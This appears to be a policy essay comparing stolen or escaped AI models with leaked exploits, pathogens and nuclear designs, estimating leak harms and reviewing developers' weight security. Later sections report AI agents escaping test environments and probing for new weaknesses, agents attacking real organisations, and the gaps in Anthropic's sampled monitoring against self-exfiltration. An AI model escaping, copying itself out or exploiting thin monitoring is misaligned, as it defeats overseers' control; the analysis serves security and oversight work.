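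The table shows the chance that a worker becomes infected, which is much higher than the chance of a pandemic. Only one of the three SARS accidents spread beyond the laboratory's staff. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infection with a highly transmissible new influenza virus would spread widely. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose experiments they had criticised, replied in 2015 that his laboratory had many more safeguards than the average one, and calculated a far lower risk. He was right that an average can mislead about a particular laboratory, but the accidents in Singapore and Beijing happened because staff did not follow the safeguards or wrongly believed they had worked. A calculation that starts from the safeguards can easily miss such failures.

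Laboratory-years, like hacking attempts on one company, are not fully independent, because several laboratories may use the same faulty method. Infections that nobody diagnoses or reports are also missing from *p*.

### EternalBlue

The NSA, the American electronic spying agency, wrote EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers. The NSA had known about the flaw for more than five years without telling Microsoft, according to The Next Web (2017). An anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the program, and nobody has publicly explained how. The group published it with similar tools on 14 April 2017, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team of the EU's institutions.

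Fortune (2017) reported that the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a fix in March, a month before the tools were published, which rules out The Next Web's account that the agency told Microsoft only after publication. Russo points out that the Shadow Brokers had at that point shown only screenshots of file names, from which the NSA could presumably tell what the group had.

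WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 28 days after publication. The program used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer by itself, locked their files and demanded a ransom. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official British inquiry, WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts, which run the hospitals, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. A security researcher stopped the attack on the evening of 12 May by activating a switch hidden in the program.

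The fix had been available for almost two months. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent urgent alerts in March and April, but it had no power to make hospitals act on them. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Every infected organisation was running Windows without the fix or a version that Microsoft no longer supported.

NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, struck on 27 June. It was disguised as ransomware but destroyed data. US prosecutors have accused six Russian GRU officers of this and other attacks. According to the Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), three of the victims lost nearly $1 billion between them. One of the three, a group of hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania, went without its main medical systems for about a week. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major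 hacks* cites estimates of up to $10 billion in losses worldwide. NotPetya could also spread using passwords it found on infected machines, so a computer with Microsoft's fix could still be infected if others on its network lacked it.

The attackers needed only weeks, whereas Pakistan had needed a decade. They still had to write programs that used EternalBlue, but the difficult part, the exploit itself, was finished and free to download.

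Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a hacking group that used versions of the NSA's tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) dates this use to March 2016. The group's versions differed from the published ones, so it may not have got them from the same source as the Shadow Brokers. It may have rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA attack.

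A secret theft and a public leak of the same tool can cause very different harm. Buckeye used the tools to spy on chosen targets, and nothing like WannaCry happened during that year. Spies have good reason to use a secret tool sparingly, because each use might reveal it. The worst damage began once the tools were public and available to people who did not care about being noticed.

### The Trenchant executive

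Trenchant, part of the American defence company L3Harris, makes exploits for the United States and its close allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, had worked for Australian intelligence. From April 2022 to August 2025, he stole at least eight components of the company's exploits and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received about $1.3 million. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

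Trenchant kept the exploits on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams copied them to a portable device. He had administrator access, so he could see the logs that might have exposed him. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he described this method to FBI agents in July 2025, presenting it as a guess at how someone might have taken the exploits.

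The company learned of its loss from the FBI in October 2024, 30 months after the first theft. It put Williams in charge of an internal inquiry, which led the company to dismiss one of his subordinates, who denied taking anything. Williams kept selling stolen code. He signed his last contract in June 2025 and sent the code days before he met the FBI.

Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified ones, and that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew they would reach the Russian government. The second argument was weak, because the broker, Operation Zero, openly advertised the Russian government as a customer. In February 2026, the judge sentenced Williams to seven years and three months in prison. Zero Day reports that a later order raised the amount he must repay to $11.3 million.

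Williams lost control of the exploits as soon as he had sold them. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports that he recognised some of his own code in the hands of a South Korean broker, and then sold the Russians at least one more tool. The US Treasury says Operation Zero passed the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user (Cybersecurity Help, *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero*).

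Another set of exploits, called Coruna, can take over an iPhone when its user visits an infected website. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three groups in 2025, each less selective than the one before, as happened with EternalBlue. In February a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using it against selected targets. By summer suspected Russian spies had planted it on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited their fake finance sites.

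Two former employees of L3Harris told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Nobody has established that Williams sold it. Google does not know how Coruna spread, and Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* also says the route is unclear.

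Apple had already fixed all the iPhone flaws that Coruna exploited by the time Google saw it in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Nobody could recall the stolen code, but it stopped working on each phone once the owner installed Apple's updates.

### How AI weights compare

| | Nuclear designs | Germs | Exploits | AI weights |
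|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has to get out | Drawings, or what someone remembers | A tiny amount, in a person, a sample or the air | A small program | A file that may take up terabytes |
| What else the taker needs | Uranium or plutonium, factories and skilled workers | Nothing, if the disease spreads between people | Targets that have not installed a fix, and some skill | Suitable chips and people who can run them |
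| How soon it is usable | After years | At once | Within weeks | Probably within days |
| Whether anyone notices the loss | Often years later | Usually when people fall ill, but the cause may stay hidden | Quickly after publication, perhaps never after a secret theft | Quickly after publication, perhaps never after a secret theft |
| Whether anyone can undo it | No, but controls on materials can slow the taker | Sometimes, by isolating patients early | Nobody can recall it, but a fix can disarm it | Nobody can recall them, and no single fix disarms them |

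Stolen model weights most resemble a stolen software exploit. Both are finished products that a thief can use immediately, copy perfectly and sell more than once. Most of the money is spent before the theft. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent for such a model to process a thousand tokens.

A stolen model would be harder to counter than a stolen exploit such as EternalBlue, which depended on one flaw that Microsoft could fix. A model has many uses, and its developer can't release an update that makes a stolen copy worse at all of them. If the main danger is that the model finds software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find the same flaws and have them fixed first. But some computers would still lack the fixes, as in the English hospitals, and other kinds of misuse would still be possible. A stolen model also keeps the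 abilities it had on the day of the theft, even as newer models surpass it, whereas an exploit tends to lose its value suddenly when a fix comes out.

The comparison is too pessimistic in two other respects. Williams could carry Trenchant's exploits out on a phone, while a frontier model might not fit on one and takes much longer to send over a network. A large model also needs expensive chips to run, whereas an exploit runs on an ordinary computer. A leaked frontier model would therefore be useful to fewer people than EternalBlue was, at least until someone compressed the model.

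Escaped AI agents are more like the laboratory accidents. The pathogens in Beijing and Sverdlovsk escaped without being stolen, and the agents that escaped in 2026 got out of environments that staff believed were sealed. In both fields, the danger also grows the more often people take the risk. But a virus carries everything it needs to infect a new host and has billions of potential hosts, while the agents still depended on their developers' servers.

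Unlike a virus, an AI agent can also look for a way out. The anthrax spores escaped because a filter was missing, whereas OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses and found a new one after the company repaired the first. The laboratory formula is therefore hard to apply to agents. Its *p* comes from decades of fairly similar work, but an agent's chance of getting out can change with each new model, so a low rate of escapes last year is weak evidence of how likely a more capable agent is to escape this year.

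The nuclear cases resemble the theft of algorithmic insights more than the theft of weights. A developer who steals a rival's training method still has to train a model, just as Kurchatov still had to build a bomb after he received Fuchs's documents. Controls on chips can slow such a developer down, as controls on centrifuge parts slowed Khan's customers. But chips are much easier to get than plutonium, because companies sell them in large numbers and rent them out by the hour.

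## How much harm would a leaked model do?

Since chips are for sale, someone who stole a model could be using it within days. How much harm that would add depends on what he would have used otherwise. A criminal who could download a nearly equal model for free gains only the difference between the two, and only until the next free model catches up. As a rough formula:

added harm = (monthly harm with the stolen model − monthly harm with the best free model) × months until a free model catches up

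Nobody has reliable figures for the harm a leaked model would do each month. Several groups have measured how many months free models take to catch up, so much of the argument is about that lag. The formula leaves out damage that continues after they have caught up, such as an epidemic or a lost lead in a race between states.

### How far behind the free models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had replaced it.

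Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag for open-weight models in the first months of 2026 on its findings page *Open-weight models*. Two sources measure the lag in hacking alone: Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with published questions from those with secret ones.

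| Source | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with published questions | 4 to 6 |
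| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 |

The three-month figure is probably too low for difficult work. A model can score higher on published tests because its developer tuned it to them or because the questions ended up in its training data, and the gap is larger on tests with secret questions. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few.

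On these figures, a stolen copy of a released model would stay ahead of the free ones for two to ten months. A thief who needed six months to get the file past an egress limit could end up with a model no better than one he could have downloaded for free. The gap is small partly because some developers distil closed models, so blocking distillation would widen it and make a stolen model more valuable.

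### The chips a thief needs

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte of memory. Four of Nvidia's B300s, data-centre chips introduced in 2025 with 288 gigabytes each, can hold the weights. With the older H100, which has 80 gigabytes, it would take 13. The model also needs memory to keep track of each conversation, so a thief would probably use a standard server with eight B300s. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, that server costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year.

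Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 needs similar equipment to run it, since its 1.56 terabytes take up six B300s. The cost of hardware therefore favors neither a stolen model nor a free one.

A server that produces 10,000 tokens per second in total can run 200 agents at once if each agent writes 50 tokens per second. The next table assumes these two speeds. For the public service, it assumes 100 million daily users with ten pages of text each, as in the earlier example of a busy service.

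| Use of the model | Chips |
|---|---|
| One working copy | 8 |
| 700 agents at once, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face | 32 |
| A public service with 100 million users a day | About 6,600 |
| Training a successor from scratch | Tens or hundreds of thousands, for weeks or months |

The figure for the public service is a minimum, because demand has peaks and models also generate reasoning that users never see. A criminal group could afford the uses in the first two rows, and could rent the chips under a false name or with a stolen card. Only a state or a large company could manage the last two. A state could save some of the cost of a successor by training a stolen model further, but it would still need many chips to use the model across its economy or to run thousands of automated researchers.

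### Criminals

Criminals can escape safeguards without stealing a model by using open-weight models, which are free to download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied when the testers asked again. These models are also cheap to run. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far.

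Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models because the developers' staff watch for attackers. He argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that an open-weight model can be more useful to them once they have removed its refusals and trained it further for attacks. Criminals could make the same changes to a stolen model, so its main advantage over an open-weight model would be the extra ability of a newer model.

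The case of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, is the closest thing to a test of how much that matters. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Within about five months, criminals got for free something close to what a leak of Mythos in April would have given them. The match may not be exact, because if Barry's six to seven months count back from August, GLM-5.3 was level with the best models of early 2026, which were weaker than Mythos.

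In the autumn, Nathan Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked, because little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3 came out. He expected attacks to increase faster, but not a new kind of disaster. Then, in late October, companies disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a costly and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

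The wave of disclosures is weak evidence against Lambert, because a disclosure often means that a defender has found the flaw and is fixing it. A better objection is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had a head start, whereas a leak of Mythos in April would have come before it. Between April and August, organisations that had been given Mythos by Anthropic used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The calm that Lambert saw in September may have been partly due to Mythos not leaking during those months.

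Those months help only if users get the fixes. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. One could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a certain website, though Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

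Biological weapons are a harder case. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Most criminals have no use for that help, so the average harm would be close to zero. But one person who wanted it could kill a great many people, and a few extra months with a stronger model might be enough. AISI cautions that its measurements of hacking ability are of little use for judging this danger.

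### A rival state

State hackers already use free models too. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a report by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled the volume of their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-weight models. In another case, up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems over four days in July and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that analysed the attack, could not tell which model directed the agents. A stolen model would give state groups a better hacking tool for some months, as it would criminals, but state groups have more people to use it and more targets.

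The argument that theft could be decisive depends mostly on the use of AI to develop better AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner made it in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays he published after leaving OpenAI. He thought it plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. A company could then run huge numbers of copies, each helping to build the next model, and progress would speed up sharply. A state that stole the weights at that point could do the same, and the United States would lose the lead that might have given it time to slow down and make its systems safe. Until then, Aschenbrenner considered the loss of know-how more urgent, and he predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within one to two years.

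More than two years later, his forecast of what models could do looks more accurate than most people expected in 2024, and unreleased models have since made discoveries in cryptography. His forecast about China is harder to assess. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American one, so the United States has lost much of its lead. But there is little public evidence that spies were responsible, and published research, distillation and the Chinese companies' own ideas could explain it.

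In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, Chinese spies steal the weights of a model called Agent-2 from the leading American company in February 2027. China stays behind because it has far fewer chips, but the gap is small. In one of the two endings, the harm comes from that small gap. The American company finds signs that a newer model is working against it, but keeps using the model because its Chinese rival is only about two months behind.

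The fictional theft is still two months away, so it is too early to check that part of the scenario. Its leading company is still working towards RAND's third level of security in 2026, which is close to what the Financial Times reported about Anthropic and OpenAI. The scenario may exaggerate how much a theft would add to the pressure to hurry, because American developers already have competitors a few months behind them, both at home and in China, and would feel much of that pressure anyway.

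In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, they would sabotage its project with cyberattacks or even by bombing its data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they were right, a theft between great powers would be less decisive, because neither side would let the other pull far ahead. But this deterrence requires each side to know roughly how advanced the other is, and a secret theft could move a state forward by months without any new construction visible to satellites.

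The same paper also called on governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", partly by protecting weights. For AI that can hack, that aim had largely failed by August 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so nobody had to steal it.

A state's gain from theft also depends on what it can build itself. Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. Judging by the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, he seems to have underestimated China. If he were right, theft would be more dangerous in one way, because a country that could not train such a model would gain most from stealing one. But the shortage of chips would limit how many copies it could run.

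### An upload for everyone

If someone posts a frontier model on a public site, anyone can download it, including criminals and rival states. As with EternalBlue, far more people could then misuse it than after a secret theft. Few people could run a trillion-parameter model at home, but small hosting companies could offer it cheaply over the internet, and others would compress it or use it to train smaller models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less.

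A public leak has some advantages over a secret theft. The developer knows about it and can warn people, and companies that previously lacked access to the model can use it to find flaws in their own systems. Saxe argues that wide access to hacking skills favours defenders, because they far outnumber attackers, have more chips and control the software under attack. This seems right over several years but more doubtful in the first weeks, because an attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw, and a hospital may take months to install an update.

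Uploading the model publicly could damage a state's lead as much as espionage would, since every rival could download the file. No rival would gain a secret advantage over the others. The developer would also lose much of its income from the model, although its next model might restore some of that.

### Models that nobody has released

All the measurements of the gap start from closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who takes a model as soon as the company has it stays ahead for the time before release plus the time free models take to catch up afterwards. If the company holds the model for three months and free models catch up three to seven months after release, the thief's lead is six to ten months. A company might also keep its strongest model private for much longer.

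A discovery in cryptography shows why those months can matter. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, both had independently found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect a newer set of US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

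The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. But someone who had stolen one of the models could have looked for the same weaknesses and used any he found while almost nobody else knew about them. An intelligence service could also apply the method to encrypted messages it recorded years ago. No open-weight model is known to have made the same discovery, so a comparison with free models would have missed this harm.

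The same example also partly supports the view that a leak would do less harm. Two companies made the discovery independently within months, which suggests that a third could too, and the joint statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones. A theft might therefore have brought the danger forward by less than it seems. The thief would also have needed to know what to ask for, and would have needed chips and mathematicians to pursue it.

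He might have gained more by stealing the findings. A mathematical result, like a training method, can be short enough for an insider to remember. As unreleased models make more such discoveries, developers will have to protect these results as carefully as the models' weights.

### The dangers of secrecy

Some people worry less about leaks than about what a few companies or governments could do with models that nobody else has. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. A company with the only model that can break a common form of encryption could read its competitors' messages. A government that controlled that company could use the model against its opponents, and outsiders might never find out.

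Governments can restrict access to closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can cut off their access in this way.

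Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether a model is safe. AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights. In the cryptography case, people who run websites and banks have to decide how urgently to replace their systems without knowing what the companies found.

The usual reply is that a company can secure its weights without hiding everything else. It can let outside testers use the model, publish the results, report accidents and give a public body access to the weights in a secure room. Theft is also a poor way to spread power. A spy who secretly copies a model gives it to one more government, which will probably be no more open about it than the company was. For people who want power more widely shared, deliberate publication is a better option because it at least allows tests and public argument beforehand.

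This reply is convincing about theft, but it assumes that companies will choose the open kind of security. Measures that keep spies out also mean fewer people know what a company is doing, and the company usually decides which outsiders may look. Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, which would run on chips like his company's. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges more caution, earns its money from closed models.

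### Facts that would decide between the positions

The most useful missing fact is how far private models are ahead of public ones. If the lead is a few weeks, the measured gaps are roughly accurate and a thief would gain little time, but if it is a year, those gaps leave out most of the danger. The companies know when each model first reached a given score, and a government could require them to report those dates in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to publish the exact dates of their discoveries in cryptography.

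How much AI speeds up AI research matters just as much. At the ordinary pace of progress, a rival that steals a model three months ahead of its own gains three months. If the best models made research five times as fast, the same lead would equal 15 months of ordinary progress, and without the theft it would keep growing while the rival worked with weaker models. The number of chips the rival has limits this gain. With a tenth as many chips as the developer it robbed, it could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, and would soon fall behind again. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strong only if research speeds up a great deal and the rival has plenty of chips.

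The best evidence of how much harm criminals would do with a leaked model will come from what people do with GLM-5.3 and its successors. Useful measures include the amount of money stolen, the number of hospitals put out of service and the time between a fix and the first attack. Counts of newly found flaws are less useful because defenders find many of them. If the better measures barely change in the year after a powerful hacking model becomes free, a leak of a similar model a few months earlier would probably not have been a disaster either. If they worsen sharply, each month of delay prevented a lot of harm. This evidence can't settle the question for biological weapons, because a single attack could outweigh years without one.

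## How well do developers protect their models now?

Anthropic and OpenAI can probably keep most criminals from stealing their models' weights, but neither is ready for a determined attack by a state. Outside reviewers reportedly hold this view of both companies, and Anthropic says much the same about itself. The public knows far less about security at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

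### The December reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, but not states.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level far below what would stop a country like China. She wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that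 such measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match the dangers they describe and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Reuters could not verify the Financial Times's account, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

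Anthropic's objection makes the rating less certain, but doesn't show that it is too low. An outside reviewer can talk to staff and study past incidents, but cannot test whether an egress limit works or look for forgotten backups, and so might miss a good defence or a serious gap. On the day of the Financial Times story, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. If Anthropic gave RAND that access, its objection would no longer apply.

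Earlier outside assessments were no more positive. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and found that some leading developers had very poor protection against spies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the recent incidents at Anthropic, put frontier companies at roughly SL3. Security may well have improved between the two assessments, but they used different methods, so comparing them is a poor way to measure progress.

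A company at SL3 is hardly better protected against a state attacker than one slightly below it. The New York Times reported on 4 December that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI-driven tool called Artex to break into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify the report, and China has denied such accusations in the past. If it is correct, state hackers have broken into organisations with decades of experience in guarding secrets, and a young company at SL3 would probably not do better at keeping them out.

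### What Anthropic's protections cover

Anthropic describes its defences in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which has an appendix on weight security. The company's main security standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to rud.is, Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and hacktivists (people who break into computers for political reasons). The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack.

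Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can stop those attackers. It knows its own systems better than any outsider and has little to gain from calling them weak, so its admission about itself is strong evidence. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because it has no inside knowledge of Google's or Meta's defences.

The limits of ASL-3 also help explain the December rating. SL3 should stop insiders as well as criminals, but ASL-3 doesn't cover the insiders with the most access. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its own standard and still fall just short of SL3, even if RAND's reviewers overlooked nothing.

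The appendix names ten controls:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | Cap how much data can leave |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second person's agreement before anyone gets access to the weights |
| Program allowlists | Let computers run only approved software |
| Hardware security keys | Require a physical device for logging in |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved computers connect |
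| Storage restrictions | Limit which cloud storage locations people can use |
| Hourly re-authentication | Makes people with special powers over cloud systems prove their identity every hour |
| Network segmentation | Divides the network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others |
| Central monitoring | Gathers activity records in one place and looks for anything unusual |
| Network source rules | Reject powerful commands from unapproved locations |

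These are sensible defences against the routes in RAND's list. A thief with a stolen password would also need the employee's security key and an approved computer. But Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, blacked out the caveats in the public version, and did not say which six controls they applied to. If the six were chosen at random, there would be only about a 13 per cent chance that both egress limits and two-party approval were free of caveats (4/10 × 3/9). Anthropic has a good reason for the secrecy, since a list of gaps would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell where the gaps are.

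Less capable models get lighter protection. According to the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, was under ASL-3, while the older Sonnet 4 was under the less extensive ASL-2. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model when better ones are free.

A thief would gain most from the models that Anthropic does not sell. According to thezvi, the August edition disclosed an internal model, called only "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Customers cannot distill the model because they have no access to it, but its weights still have to be on servers that staff and agents can use. Anthropic's admission about states presumably applies to those servers too.

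### Watching the models inside

Anthropic also counts weight security among its defences against its own models, in case one tries to copy itself out. It relies on monitoring to catch such an attempt. AI monitors read records of internal use after the event and pass about 50 cases a week to human reviewers, but they read very different shares of the traffic. According to rud.is, one monitor checks all the written reasoning from the most common agent software. Another, which sees the instructions as well as the model's output, checks these shares:

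| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Commands with significant effects from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other requests that involve tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, and not consistently |

The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all took place in the traffic where the monitor checked 0.2 per cent of requests. If an agent makes 100 requests and the monitor picks requests independently, it has about an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.998^100). The monitor must also detect that something is wrong in the requests it checks.

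A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic acknowledges that the system doesn't cover all use of agents and has simple ways to be switched off. Anthropic left the details out of the public version partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

Anthropic still thinks it would probably catch a model that tried to copy itself out of the company's systems. thezvi is "unconvinced that they can reliably stop future self-exfiltration", partly because Anthropic noticed its agents' attacks on real organisations only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring in general, but it is weaker evidence about the security of the weights. The attacks happened during tests on equipment with no access to Anthropic's sensitive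 systems, and the company may watch the servers that hold the weights more closely.

### Why the task is getting harder

Anthropic expects weight security to become more difficult for three reasons, one of which is that it keeps adding computing power from several providers, some with more mature security than others. Each new data centre may hold another copy of the weights, and a thief can target the least secure one. Anthropic could keep its best models out of less secure data centres, but it would then have fewer chips for them.

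AI is improving faster than companies can improve their defences. Attackers can use a better model as soon as they get hold of it. A company can use the same model to find its own flaws, but it still has to fix each one without interrupting its service.

The last reason is that Anthropic's other safeguards, which now include keeping more records of customer requests, make theft more attractive by comparison. This applies mainly to attackers who need the newest model, since others can use a free one.

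### Do data-centre staff count as insiders?

Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic meets the limited standard it set itself. The dispute concerned version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the protection each class of model needs. Anthropic began applying the policy's ASL-3 standard in May 2025 and published a report covering the attackers it considered, its security measures and its audits.

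That version excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It did not exclude corporate spies.

Anthropic's models run partly on computers owned by other companies, such as Amazon and Google. One critic argued that if a team at one of these companies stole the models, it would be ordinary corporate espionage, which Anthropic had promised to withstand. Anthropic's policy appeared to define insiders as its own employees, so the cloud company's staff would be outsiders. They would not be working for a state, and would hardly need a chain of zero-days to get into machines their employer owned. The critic thought Anthropic probably could not withstand such a theft and had therefore broken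 its commitment.

An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did not cover this threat, citing the 14 May 2025 update that narrowed its scope. The employee also doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. The critic answered that authorisation was irrelevant, because a thief needs only physical or digital access to a machine that processes the weights. Another reply was that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an attacker outside the policy's scope as a security incident.

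Both readings are awkward for Anthropic. If data-centre staff are outsiders, the company probably promised more than it could deliver. If they are insiders, it kept its promise, but the promise never covered what may be a large number of people at other companies. The critic has the stronger case on the wording, because the policy described insiders as employees. Anthropic's reply plausibly explains what it meant, but a security commitment is less useful if people outside the company have to challenge it to learn what it excludes.

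On either reading, a developer that rents computers depends on the owner's security and can reduce that dependence only through measures such as confidential inference. Anthropic's own concern about its providers' uneven security supports the critic on this point.

### What the other developers have promised

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the original signatories. The promise included no specific level of security, so it is hard to tell when a company has broken it.

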